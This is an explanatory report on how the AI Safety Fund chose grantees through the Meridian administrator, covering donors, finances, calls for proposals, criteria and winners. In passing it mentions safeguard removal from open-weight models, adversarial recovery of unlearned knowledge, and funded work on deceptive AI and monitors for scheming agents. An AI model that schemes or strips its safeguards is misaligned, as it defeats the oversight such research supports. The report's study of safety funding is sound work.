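# How the AI Safety Fund chose its grantees through an outside administrator

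## The fund, its donors and its outside administrator

The AI Safety Fund (AISF) is a pool of a little over $10 million that pays outside researchers to study the safety of advanced AI systems. Four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced it with four philanthropic donors on 25 October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum ("the Forum"), an industry body the companies had founded earlier that year. The companies planned to have an outside organization run the fund, and the job went to the Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit consultancy. Its affiliate Meridian Prime received the money and issued the calls for proposals, the public documents that invite applications and set out topics, limits and criteria. Meridian closed in 2025, and the Forum has managed the fund itself since then.

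The fund pays mostly for testing. The companies' launch announcement, published on OpenAI's website as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), gives priority to new evaluations, which test what a model can do, and red teaming, which is structured probing of a system for harmful capabilities. Some of the work consists of uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without help from an AI system. Morgan State University, a recipient listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, has a grant for such a study of cybersecurity work. The models tested are frontier models, which the Forum's *Our mission* page defines as general-purpose models that outperform all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

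The companies are paying people to look for faults in products like their own, and a grantee who finds a fault may well find it in a funder's model. It therefore matters who holds the money and who picks the grantees. An outside administrator is an organisation, separate from the donors, that holds the money, issues the calls for proposals and runs the review. Under staff review, by contrast, employees of the company that pays for the grants choose who gets them.

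### The companies and their industry body

The Forum is a nonprofit but not a charity. It is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce, and is funded by fees from its member firms. The announcement that launched the fund also named the Forum's first executive director, Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Representatives of the member firms make up the operating board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six of them, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of whom hold policy or public-affairs jobs. The only member companies that paid into the fund are the Forum's four founders, which do not include Amazon or Meta.

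The Forum is also small, with reported operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025, so the fund was several times the Forum's annual revenue. In the Forum's founding text, *Our purpose*, the companies were still promising to work out a charter, governance and funding. The Forum would therefore have had trouble running a grant programme itself, which is a reason to hire an outside administrator. The companies did not give that reason, and the launch announcement names Meridian without explaining the choice.

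Earlier in 2023 the companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. In its announcement, the Forum described the fund as an important part of keeping that pledge, so the gift served the donors as well as the research.

### The philanthropic donors

The other four donors named at the launch were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds work on AI and data for public benefit; the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a large Californian foundation built on the Hewlett-Packard fortune; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Schmidt and Tallinn thus each had ties to one of the companies also named as donors.

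According to a footnote in the announcement, Packard intended to give but had not yet formally committed the money. By April 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* listed Packard among the funders without that caveat. The same post replaced Eric Schmidt with Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation that he and Wendy Schmidt fund.

In OpenAI's copy of the launch text, the companies also expect further contributions from other partners. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* is nearly identical but omits that sentence. In December 2025, the list of named supporters still had the same eight entries as at the start.

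### Meridian, under two names

The launch announcement named the Meridian Institute as administrator, but Meridian's own notice, preserved on the grant-listing site Granted AI, named Meridian Prime. The April 2024 post used both names for the same role. Two documents for applicants used Meridian Prime. UC Santa Cruz's *Open Call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund Awards* (2024) listed it as the funder, and its name appears at the top of the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents.

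Meridian Prime, one of three linked Meridian organisations, was a 501(c)(3) charity dating from 2022. Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, a profile on a site that compiles nonprofit records, shows that for fiscal 2021 and 2023 the organisation filed only the Form 990-N, a very short return for organisations that normally take in $50,000 a year or less. It then received more than $12 million in a single year. Because Meridian Prime would own the money but had no track record of its own, the donors were relying on the reputation of the wider Meridian group.

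The main dates are these. Most come from the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page and from an earlier version of that page.

- 25 October 2023: the companies and the philanthropic donors announce the fund, with Meridian as administrator.
- April 2024: the Forum announces a first round of solicited grants, which go to researchers whom the funder invited to apply, without an open competition.
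- December 2024: open calls are out, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents among other topics. They close in January 2025.
- June 2025: Meridian announces that it will close, and the Forum begins to manage the fund directly.
- November 2025: the Forum awards the second round, to 11 recipients. It publishes their names on 11 December.
- 2026: the Forum keeps the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks. Its fund page lists two rounds and no third.

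### Keep the money or give it away

Before settling the topics, forms or reviewers, anyone designing a fund like this has to decide whether the donors will keep the money and take advice on it or give it to a separate legal body.

A company that keeps the money in-house sets aside a budget, recruits respected advisers and signs each grant agreement itself. Even if the advisers are fully independent, the company can still reject their recommendation, shrink the budget next quarter or drop the programme, and nobody outside has legal grounds to object. The advantages are that it can move quickly, doesn't have to pay a second organisation, and avoids the risk of that organisation becoming insolvent while holding the money. The arrangement is awkward with four companies and four philanthropists, because either every donor signs for its own share of each grant or one donor signs for all of them.

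If the donors instead give the money away, it becomes the recipient's property. They can attach conditions beforehand, and afterward they can ask questions, complain or decline to give again, but they can't take a grant away from a researcher whose findings they dislike. The drawbacks are the administrator's costs, some distance from the people who know the technology best, and the risk that the administrator gets into financial trouble.

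In a donor-advised fund, a charity owns the money and the donor keeps a right to recommend grants. The charity can refuse these recommendations but seldom does. US charities must declare on their annual tax return whether they keep such funds, or similar accounts where donors have a right to advise on how the money is distributed. Meridian Prime answered no on its final return, which covers the year it closed. The return is available on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' electronic filings.

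The donors could also have paid the money to the Forum. A US private foundation can give to a public charity with few formalities, but to give to a business league such as the Forum it has to make a prior inquiry, sign a special agreement, collect reports and account for the spending to the tax authority. The companies could not have counted payments to the Forum as charitable gifts. The operating board in charge of the money would also have consisted of the companies' own representatives. Each of these is a good reason to use a charity, though it may not have been the donors' reason.

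Owning the money is separate from choosing the grantees, though people often confuse the two. A company can give its money away and still lend its staff as reviewers, or it can keep the money and bind itself to an outside panel's decisions. OpenAI used both models in 2024, when its nonprofit arm paid universities directly for research and also gave to Meridian Prime.

### What the board controls, and what a donor can still ask for

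When a donor gives a charity money for a named purpose, the charity may legally spend it only on that purpose. Such donations are called restricted funds. The charity's board still decides nearly everything else, including who gets a grant, how much, when and on what terms, and whether to hire reviewers or set up committees. It can't use the money for another purpose, even to keep the charity open, unless the donor releases the restriction or a court changes it.

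On the standard tax return, a charity with donor-advised funds must state whether it has told donors in writing that the assets are its property and under its "exclusive legal control". It must also state whether it has told them that grant money must serve charitable purposes and not the donor's benefit. Neither question applied to Meridian Prime, which reported having no donor-advised funds. But if a charity has exclusive control even where donors have a right to advise, its control over an ordinary restricted gift is no weaker.

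Meridian Prime's board had eight voting directors at the end, with Kevin Cavanaugh as chair and Christie Todd Whitman, a former governor of New Jersey, as vice chair. According to the final return, no outside party had the power to appoint directors or needed to approve the board's governance decisions, so neither the Forum nor any donor had formal power over either. The return also lists all eight directors as independent, which for tax purposes means roughly that a director takes no pay from the charity and has no sizeable business dealings with it. A director who worked for a donor could still count as independent. Conflict-of-interest policies cover such ties, setting out which ties to donors or applicants bar a person from applying, reviewing or deciding. Meridian Prime had one for its directors.

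The eight directors each worked an average of one hour a week, and the return lists no employees. That was enough time to approve a slate of grants but not to read a hundred technical proposals, so the people Meridian engaged, with whatever help they took, must have done the real evaluation. The companies had promised an advisory committee for this purpose, made up of outside experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience.

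A donor has almost all of its leverage before it makes the gift. It can define the purpose narrowly or broadly, and it can pay in instalments, holding back the next one until a report arrives. It can also require the return of unspent money, or a say in who takes over if the charity closes. The donor is also safer with a written right to sue, because US courts have often turned away donors who tried to enforce a gift without one. The state attorney general is usually the one who enforces gifts. A donor can't lawfully ask for a grant that serves its private interest, and it can't keep the final word on every grantee and still claim to have made a gift.

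The Forum's public pages do not include the gift agreements, so it is unknown how much of this the fund's donors asked for. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 has only a general description of its nonprofit's requirements. The nonprofit may require a written agreement and periodic reports on the use of the money, depending on the grantee and the size and type of grant. The return does not show whether it required either of Meridian Prime.

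### The money

Meridian Prime's accounts are the best public evidence on the fund's finances, but the 2024 figures come from the prior-year column of the final return, and Siviq has only summary data for the 2024 return itself. The figures may also cover October 2023 to September 2024 rather than the calendar year, because Cause IQ lists Meridian Prime's fiscal year as ending in September.

Contributions for the year came to $12,862,406. Investment income added $238,234, for total revenue of $13,100,640. Expenses were $1,894,303, all listed under "other expenses", with nothing for salaries. The difference between revenue and expenses, $11,206,337, equals the net assets on the year-end balance sheet, so Meridian Prime must have begun the year with no net assets.

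Of that $11,206,337, donors had restricted $11,085,223, leaving only $121,114, about 1%, for the board to use at its discretion. If an administrator in that position loses its other income, it can't lawfully use the restricted money to fill the gap, so it can fail while holding millions of dollars. Donors who look only at a prospective administrator's total assets will miss this risk, which shows up in its unrestricted assets.

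These totals include money for other projects, since Meridian Prime described its work as "fiscal donorship services" plus a donor collaborative fund for AI safety. Impala, another aggregator of nonprofit data, lists the Rockefeller Foundation and the New Tamarind Foundation among Meridian Prime's funders, and neither appears on any list of AISF donors. The return does not split the restricted balance by project or show how much of the $1.9 million in expenses went to running the fund, so that figure cannot be taken as the cost of outside administration.

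The donors' individual amounts are patchier still.

| Donor | Amount on record | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1,000,000 in 2024, for "AI Safety Fund" | OpenAI's tax return |
| Eric Schmidt / Schmidt Sciences | $1,000,000, from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation | Cause IQ |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,000,000 in 2023, as "general support" for Meridian Prime | Tallinn's list of donations |
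| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | No amount published by the Forum | |
| McGovern Foundation, Packard Foundation | No amount published by the Forum | |

OpenAI's $1 million is about 8% of Meridian Prime's contributions for the year. That share is only a rough guide to scale, because OpenAI's return covers calendar 2024. If Meridian Prime's fiscal year did end in September, a payment made in the last three months of 2024 would fall in its next fiscal year. The payment is public only because OpenAI's nonprofit parent made it, and nonprofits have to list their grants. Ordinary companies don't, so the other three companies' shares may never become public unless they choose to publish them. Private foundations list their grants in annual returns, so McGovern's and Packard's amounts should be available there.

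The figure for Tallinn's gift comes from a reader who sorted Tallinn's published list by size in a comment under *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. Cause IQ lists $1,000,000 in general support to Meridian Prime from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give. The sum and the label match those of Tallinn's gift, but no document connects the two entries, so they may be one gift or two. General support is by definition unrestricted, yet Meridian Prime finished its year with only $121,114 in unrestricted money, so it had either spent the rest by then or booked the gift as restricted. The date of Tallinn's gift also helps establish when the return's "2024" year began. The return shows no contributions in the year before, which fits a start in October 2023 better than one in January 2024.

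The three known amounts add up to $3 million. Since the fund totaled at least $10 million, the other five donors must have given at least $7 million, or $1.4 million each on average, unless OpenAI, Schmidt or Tallinn also gave in other years. The record does not show how much of that came from the three companies and how much from the two foundations, so it is unclear whether the fund was mainly industry money.

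The fund's total was given as "over $10 million" at launch and as $12 million in the Forum's annual report. That report lists $4 million for 12 recipients in the first round and more than $5.2 million for 11 in the second, or roughly $9.2 million together. In the report's opening letter, however, Meserole writes that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the fund. The report does not explain the difference between the two allocation figures or give the fund's remaining balance.

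The Forum announced in April 2024 that the first-round awards were under way, but Meridian Prime's 2024 column shows $0 in grants paid. Its balance sheet also shows $0 in grants payable, the line for grants promised but not yet paid. The final return marks the accrual method, under which a charity books an unconditional grant as an expense when it makes the promise, so slow payment alone should have left an amount on one of those lines. Grants that depend on milestones are an exception, because they aren't booked until the milestone is met. A September year-end would also put awards made after that month outside the 2024 column. The Forum gives neither the terms of the first-round grants nor their payment dates, so neither explanation can be checked.

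The Forum counts $4 million awarded, while the administrator's return shows nothing paid, and the Forum's annual report does not mention the gap. The closest thing to a documented explanation is a note in the final return, where Meridian Prime wrote that losing critical financial staff and access to its financial management system during its closure had impaired its ability to get key financial information. But the note is attached to the line that reconciles net assets for the closing year, and it mentions neither the first round nor the 2024 column.

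## Choosing research areas and writing the calls

The fund began with a broad interest in testing AI models. Fourteen months later, Meridian Prime had issued three calls for proposals, each four or five pages long. Whoever writes a call has a good deal of influence over what gets funded, because researchers mostly apply for what the funder has invited and reviewers can choose only among the applications they receive.

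### Priorities before the calls

At the launch, the companies tied the fund's two priorities, evaluations and red teaming, to "potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier systems". In the same announcement, the Frontier Model Forum published its own definition of red teaming, so the donors defined one of the fund's two main methods from the start. They also promised a call within a few months, but the first open call came almost thirteen months later.

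Meridian spent part of that time on the solicited grants, which went to new evaluations, red teaming and benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule). In its April 2024 update, which the Frontier Model Forum posted, Meridian listed three core areas for the upcoming open rounds: identifying safety-critical risks from frontier models, assessing strategies for dealing with those risks, and putting mitigations in place. These are stages of work more than subjects, and nearly any technical safety project would fit one of them. Meridian also asked researchers for input on the agenda through an online form, but neither it nor the Forum appears to have published the replies.

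In April Meridian still hoped to attract people who would build models "aligned with human values". By the first half of 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's page on the fund described its aim as reducing risks to public safety and security, and did not mention alignment. Different organisations wrote the two texts, so the change may be one of phrasing, but the word "alignment" doesn't appear in any of the calls either.

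The Frontier Model Forum had been setting its own priorities over the same months. In August 2024 it reported five workstreams, which are standing groups of member-company experts and outsiders. They covered biology, cyber threats, model security, evaluation practice and safety frameworks, the published rules by which a company decides what precautions a dangerous capability requires. The Forum also said that another call would come in the fall.

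### Biosecurity

Meridian Prime opened the AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call on 18 November 2024, with six topics. Four of them were about measuring how much a language model, alone or combined with specialised biological software, could help someone misuse biology. Meridian wanted benchmarks and uplift studies for these four, and red teaming as well for one of them.

The other two topics are about prevention. In unlearning, a developer tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so that nobody can extract it. Meridian pointed to the known weakness that users can often recover the supposedly deleted knowledge with adversarial prompts or a little extra training, and it wanted methods that hold up against both. Tamper resistance is a related problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain until the safeguards are gone.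 Meridian wanted safeguards that are hard to remove this way.

### Cybersecurity

The AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity call opened the same day with four topics. The first covers benchmarks and uplift studies of what models can do in an attack. The second covers how to run an uplift study properly and is the most exact passage in any of the three calls. Participants should come from relevant backgrounds and skill levels, and researchers should compare AI help with several alternatives, including ordinary tools, internet access and coaching by an expert. The choice of comparison matters a lot because novices with a chatbot might beat novices with nothing, but without an internet-only group, a study can't rule out that a search engine would have helped them just as much.

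For the third topic, Meridian wanted teams to work with psychologists and behavioural scientists on attacks that exploit people, such as phishing, and to test models with images and video as well as text. The fourth topic was methods for forecasting how AI will change the cost of security work and the number of attacks.

All of these topics involve measurement or prediction. The cybersecurity list includes nothing like unlearning or tamper resistance, so it omits mitigations, the third of Meridian's April areas. Applicants could still have proposed a mitigation, because the eligibility rules covered "improving" safety as well as evaluating it.

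### AI agents and synthetic media

On 16 December Meridian Prime added the AI Safety Fund's call on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Here the balance tips towards building things. The five topics are:

- Identity systems for agents, so that others can check which agent they are dealing with and whether someone has altered it.
- Oversight inside organisations, including records of who deployed an agent and which changes to it were legitimate.
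- Emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected conduct that appears as agents become more complex, and ways to test whether an agent stays stable over time.
- Scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that do more than people can check by hand, partly with the help of other AI systems.
- Authentication of synthetic media, including tests of whether watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints survive attempts to remove or forge them.

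The last topic has little to do with supervising agents, and the call's title, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*, does not mention it. A watermarking researcher skimming a list of open calls could easily have missed this one. The Frontier Model Forum later described the call as covering AI agent evaluation and synthetic content, but none of the 11 project titles from that round is plainly about synthetic media.

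### Budgets and deadlines

| | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | AI agents and synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 18 November 2024 | 18 November 2024 | 16 December 2024 |
| Proposals due | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 |
| Budget per project | $350,000 to $600,000 | $350,000 to $600,000 | At most $500,000 |
| Projects planned | 8 to 10 across both calls | 8 to 10 across both calls | No number given |
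| Longest project | One year | One year | One year |
| Models covered | Frontier models, their applications, or relevant tools | Frontier models and their deployed versions | Frontier models and their deployed versions |

Eight projects at the bottom of the range would have cost $2.8 million, and ten at the top would have cost $6 million. Meridian said it might fund more if the proposals were good enough. With applicants' permission, it might also pass strong applications to other philanthropists, which could help more projects get funding at little cost to the fund.

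The upper limit was firm. The lower figure only described what Meridian planned to pay, but it probably still influenced applicants. Spending $350,000 in a year usually means paying several salaries, so the range suits an established team better than a doctoral student, even though independent researchers were eligible. The agents call had no lower figure, which left more room for small projects.

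The one-year limit favours research with a clear end product, such as a benchmark, which a team can build in a year. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, did roughly that with a first-round grant, producing a 322-question test of whether models can troubleshoot virology work. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported the test as complete in June 2025. It's much harder to plan a year's work when nobody yet knows what a result would look like, as is the case for a good deal of basic safety research.

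Applicants had nine weeks for the first two calls and about six and a half for the third, with the winter holidays in the middle of both periods. The first two calls accepted questions for one week. UC Santa Cruz circulated its notice to staff on 4 December, nine days after the question period ended, and applicants there also had to meet the university's internal deadlines.

### How the wording narrowed the field

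In the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls, the phrase "frontier AI models" links to the Forum's own definition. Under its 12-month rule, a model counts as frontier until a better one has been in wide use for a year. If a model comes out in January and a stronger one follows in June, the January model still counts until the next June, which is sensible for a year-long project.

But the Frontier Model Forum wrote this definition "for purposes related to its membership", to decide which companies could join. Once Meridian adopted it, it also determined which models researchers could study. Companies outside the Forum can build frontier models too, but there is a large overlap between these models and the members' products. The definition excluded smaller models and older ones that many people still use. The biosecurity call also allowed research on specialised biological tools.

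In April 2024 Meridian said it would fund only research on deployed versions of frontier models, and the cybersecurity and agents calls kept most of that wording. This rule helps researchers stay independent, because they can test a deployed model with an ordinary paid account and do not need the developer's permission. It also means that their findings come only after release. Testing a model before release requires access that only the developer can give, and the fund's calls did not offer any.

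Research on unlearning and tamper resistance involves editing a model's weights, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept the weights of their best models private. Outside researchers proposing this work would have had to use an open-weight model strong enough to meet the Forum's definition, or apply under the biosecurity call, which had a looser scope. A few open-weight models probably met the definition in late 2024.

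Two of the calls also came with reading lists. The biosecurity list has nine entries, including a paper from Anthropic and an OpenAI study of whether its model helps people plan biological threats. The agents list has seven, and donors' staff contributed to at least four of them. One is by OpenAI, and another is the same Anthropic paper, this time listed under its lead author's name. A third describes AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for making several AI agents work together, and a fourth, on watermarking, has co-authors from Google DeepMind. Only one of the four is recognizable as a donor's work from the list itself.

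Applicants learn from lists like these which risks and methods the funder has in mind, and a study modelled on OpenAI's will tend to share its assumptions. But the companies publish much of the work in this field, so a list without them would look strange. The biosecurity list also includes a piece by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, whose title recommends risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools. Meridian was offering to fund evaluations of those tools, among other things. Including the piece suggests that whoever compiled the list was not trying to shield the companies' preferred methods from criticism.

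Each call also welcomed "other relevant topics", but only within its own domain. Applicants could submit new ideas about biosecurity to the biosecurity call, for example, but they had nowhere to submit ideas that fell outside every call's domain.

### Subjects no call invited

None of the three calls covered interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. They also left out training methods meant to give a model the goals its developers intended, although scalable oversight comes close. They did not cover the theft of model weights, even though the Frontier Model Forum had a workstream on security, or chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which the Forum's mission page now lists next to biological ones as a main concern. Social harms such as bias and job losses were also absent, as was the conduct of the companies themselves, such as how they decide that a model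 is ready for release or whether they keep their safety promises.

Policy research was in a worse position than the others because all three calls were open only to technical research projects. Meridian wrote in every call that critical views of the funders would not rule a proposal out. That protects a critical researcher who studies models, but it does little for someone who wants to study the companies, since none of the topics would have suited the project.

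Other funders set a different scope for their calls. Open Philanthropy, the large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, issued a *Request for Proposals* on technical safety for 2025 that starts from the danger that AI systems could be misaligned and pursue goals of their own. Its *Request for proposals* on AI governance covered research projects, training and mentorship programmes, and general support for organisations. The AI Safety Fund's open calls did not invite proposals for training programmes or general support.

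Work on the omitted subjects could still get funding. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the first, solicited round included work on identifying deceptive AI behaviour, and in the second round Apollo Research won a grant for monitors that look for scheming by AI agents. A determined applicant could therefore get a misalignment project through the agents call. But nobody can count the people who didn't apply because they concluded from the calls that their subject wasn't wanted.

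### Donor preference or a small budget

One possible explanation is that the member companies steered the fund towards subjects they liked, and some evidence supports this. Biology and cyber threats were the first two workstreams the Forum listed three months before the calls, and its *AI-Bio Workstream* page describes a programme of threat models, evaluations and mitigations that overlaps heavily with the biosecurity call. The Forum made a similar choice when it funded research directly. With Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, it is funding a large laboratory uplift study in which novices attempt a procedure with the help of either an AI model or only the internet.

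The calls don't fully match the five workstreams, though. Agents and synthetic media fit none of them, and no call invited work on weight security, which matches one exactly. It's hard to see why companies would want to keep outside researchers from working on how to protect the companies' own property.

The companies' giving elsewhere also counts against the idea that they avoid alignment. OpenAI and Microsoft have since joined the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, more than five times its one recorded gift to the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic are in the project too. Because the companies joined later, after the institute had chosen the subject, this can't show what they wanted in 2024, but it does make a settled dislike of alignment research unlikely.

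The other explanation is limited money. Meridian had eight to ten projects to fund across the first two calls, so covering every omitted subject would have meant giving about one grant to each and finding reviewers who knew each field. Other small funders also narrow their scope. The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, planned to give about $5 million a year across the four areas of its *Secure AI Grant*.

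A small budget explains why Meridian's list of research areas was short, but not why it chose those areas. Foresight's four areas include neurotechnology and the automation of research, which Meridian left out. The UK AI Security Institute gave 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, so at most £4 million, for work on protecting social systems and critical infrastructure from AI-related risks. Its programme was about the same size as the fund's second round but covered almost none of the same subjects. If Meridian cared mainly about focus, it's odd that it added watermarking to a call about agents.

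Most plausibly, the budget forced a short list of research areas and the Forum's existing interests determined the first two, which need not mean that anyone was trying to avoid awkward subjects. The lack of research on company conduct is a separate matter that dates from the launch, when the donors publicly announced a fund for technical testing, as they were entitled to do. Critics can fairly complain that the fund should have paid for scrutiny of the companies, but their complaint is with the purpose the donors set, not with how Meridian carried it out.

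### Who drafted the topics

Meridian Prime's name is at the top of each call, and the text refers to "our recommendations" and "our grant evaluators". This makes Meridian responsible for the calls, but no call names an author or shows who thought of the topics.

Company staff may well have contributed. Granted AI's copy of Meridian's launch notice says Meridian planned to work with the Forum and draw on the technical expertise of its member companies. Meridian also promised an advisory board to guide the fund's strategy and priorities, but this could be a copying error, because the sentence is almost identical to the Forum's announcement of an advisory board for itself, with the fund's name substituted. The companies had promised an advisory committee for the fund, but the April 2024 update mentions it only as a source of guidance on sharing results.

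From the second page on, the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls still carry the header of another document, a May 2024 draft of the fund's terms of reference for technical review. So Meridian was writing rules for reviewers six months before it opened the calls, and someone reused the file. The header doesn't show who proposed the topics or whether anyone at a member company saw them before publication.

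The overlap with the Forum's workstreams has at least three possible explanations. Company experts might have suggested the subjects, Meridian might have taken them from the Forum's published list, or the Forum and Meridian might both have followed what most people in the field were worried about in 2024. A similar fund could help outsiders see where its subjects came from by listing the drafters' names and employers at the end of each call, along with a summary of researchers' comments.

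## Reviewing proposals and choosing grantees

For the first of the fund's two rounds, Meridian invited researchers to apply, and for the second it held an open competition through the three calls.

### Invitations in the first round

In its April 2024 update on the Frontier Model Forum's website, Meridian did not explain how it had drawn up the invitation list, who had suggested the names, or whether anyone outside Meridian had read the proposals. It promised to name the recipients on the fund's website in July, but the names did not come out until November. The November update also advertised the coming open calls, and the Frontier Model Forum linked to it for the initial cohort when it announced the second round.

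The late list is a small fault. Meridian never explained how people got onto the invitation list, which matters more because the choice of whom to invite largely determines who gets a solicited grant.

Inviting applicants still has advantages. It is fast. Meridian was making awards within six months of the fund's launch, whereas applicants in the open round waited about ten months after the January 2025 deadlines, and Meridian closed during that wait. Invitations also suit subjects in which only a few groups can do the work, such as tests of hazardous biological knowledge. A funder may also prefer not to publish a detailed list of the dangers it thinks nobody is measuring. And when applicants are invited, hardly anyone spends weeks on a proposal that fails.

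An invitation-only round limits a funder to people that it or its contacts have heard of. In a field as small as AI safety, those contacts are likely to include the donors. If a donor company suggested a laboratory it got on well with, there would be no rejected applicants to object. The public record contains no evidence that this happened in the first round, but such a suggestion would not appear there.

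A funder can reduce the risk without giving up the speed. It can ask several people who don't work together to suggest groups, take short proposals from more groups than it can fund, and pay an outside specialist to read each one. Afterwards it can publish the number of groups it invited and the names of the people who suggested them.

### The open competition

In the second round, anyone who met the eligibility rules could apply, and applicants had the same information. Meridian scheduled its answers to questions about the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls for 9 December 2024. The AI Safety Fund text shows that Meridian referred applicants in the agents call to those answers, because the general ones applied to them too. When researchers are invited to apply, they can usually call the funder with questions, which gives them an unfair advantage.

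The 11 grants came from more than 100 proposals, a success rate below 11%. The Frontier Model Forum gave no exact number of proposals and no breakdown by call, so one call may have been far more competitive than another. The grants averaged more than $450,000 based on a total of over $5 million, or about $473,000 based on the $5.2 million in the Forum's annual report. First-round grants averaged about $333,000.

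An open competition takes a lot of applicants' and reviewers' time. If each proposal took one person two weeks, the 89 or more unsuccessful ones would have taken over three years of work, much of it by the safety researchers the fund was meant to support. With three reviewers per proposal and two hours per review, 100 proposals would take 600 hours to review, or 15 full working weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute spread this burden differently in its Alignment Project. The institute reports receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 of them for full applications and made 60 grants. It funded under 8% of all applications, a lower share than the AISF did, but about 59% of those it shortlisted. Both funders therefore had roughly 100 serious proposals, of which the institute funded 60 and the AISF funded 11.

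The AISF calls don't mention a first stage of this kind. A two-page outline would probably have saved applicants a good deal of wasted effort, but it adds some weeks, and reviewers with only two pages to go on may rely more on names they know.

### The eight criteria

Meridian published the same eight criteria in all three calls, with small wording changes to fit each subject. The fullest version is in the AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call.

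| Criterion | What the applicant had to show |
|---|---|
| Impact | The work could improve safety measures, and people could put the results into practice |
| Feasibility | A clear timeline with milestones, and a plan for likely difficulties |
| Relevance | A direct application to frontier models, and a grasp of existing research |
| Peer review | A plan for getting feedback from other researchers and having them validate the findings |
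| Technical qualifications | A track record in AI safety and in the subject of the call |
| Ethics | Safety protocols for the research itself, for sensitive data and for dangerous findings |
| Equity | How the project would advance equity and diversity in the research community |
| Accessibility | Open-source release, or a justification for limiting access |

Three of these need explanation. "Peer review" refers to what the applicant would do with the results, not to how Meridian reviewed proposals. Under "technical qualifications", Meridian said it would consider people without a track record if their project was particularly well scoped and promising. It suggested that they name advisers with the right expertise. Under "ethics", it told biosecurity applicants not to mislead outside contractors or cloud laboratories, which run experiments to order. This rule is sensible because a study of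 whether an AI system can get suspicious work past a contractor might well involve deceiving one.

Some of the criteria conflict. A complete test of dangerous knowledge is most useful when every developer can run it, but wide access also raises the risk that someone will misuse it. Meridian asked applicants to justify any limits on access and left its evaluators to weigh the benefits against the risks. The "relevance" criterion also fits poorly with the biosecurity call's eligibility rules, which let applicants work on specialised biological tools without using a frontier model. Those applicants still had to show that their work applied directly to frontier models. The California Institute of Technology won a grant for detecting biological threats that mimic known proteins, so either the reviewers interpreted the criterion broadly or the project has a part its title doesn't mention.

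The list omits two common criteria, originality and value for money. Applicants had to explain how their work related to existing research, but not show that it was original. Both omissions are defensible. Repeating somebody else's test on new models, for example, is often useful even though it is rarely original. But if reviewers ignore cost, a $350,000 project has no advantage over an equally good one at $600,000, and applicants will tend to ask for the maximum.

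None of the calls gives weights, a scoring scale or a pass mark, and the choice of weights can change which proposal wins. For example, reviewers might mark two imaginary proposals out of five on each criterion. The first gets 5 for impact, relevance and qualifications, 4 for feasibility, 3 for peer review and ethics, and 2 for equity and accessibility, for a total of 29. The second gets 3 for impact and qualifications, 5 for equity and accessibility, and 4 for everything else, for a total of 32. With equal weights, the second proposal wins. If impact counts three times, the first wins by 39 to 38.

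Either weighting is reasonable, but choosing one after reading the proposals is risky because the people choosing can see which applicants will benefit. A funder can remove the temptation to favor certain applicants by setting the weights beforehand and recording the date, even if it never publishes them.

Meridian may have done this. It described the published list as an "outline" of its evaluators' criteria, so a fuller version may exist, most likely in the terms of reference for technical review that Meridian was drafting in May 2024. Terms of reference normally specify how many reviewers read each proposal, how they score it, when they must recuse themselves and whether the people who sign the grants must follow their ranking. Neither Meridian nor the Forum appears to have published the document. The calls name no reviewers, and the Forum mentioned only a "rigorous review process" when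 it announced the winners.

### The 11 winners

The Forum did not say which call each project had answered. The titles settle most cases.

| Recipient | Subject of the project | Likely call |
|---|---|---|
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting protein-based biological threats with AI | Biosecurity |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks | Biosecurity |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-designed experiments | Biosecurity, probably |
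| Morgan State University | People's performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI | Cybersecurity |
| Nemesys Insights | "ICS" benchmark and uplift study | Cybersecurity, probably |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of AI agents that operate computers | Cybersecurity, possibly agents |
| Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming by AI agents | Agents |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents | Agents |
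| University of Toronto | How agents sanction one another in groups | Agents |
| SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Biosecurity or agents |
| FAR.AI | The gap between safety measures and attackers in language models | Unclear |

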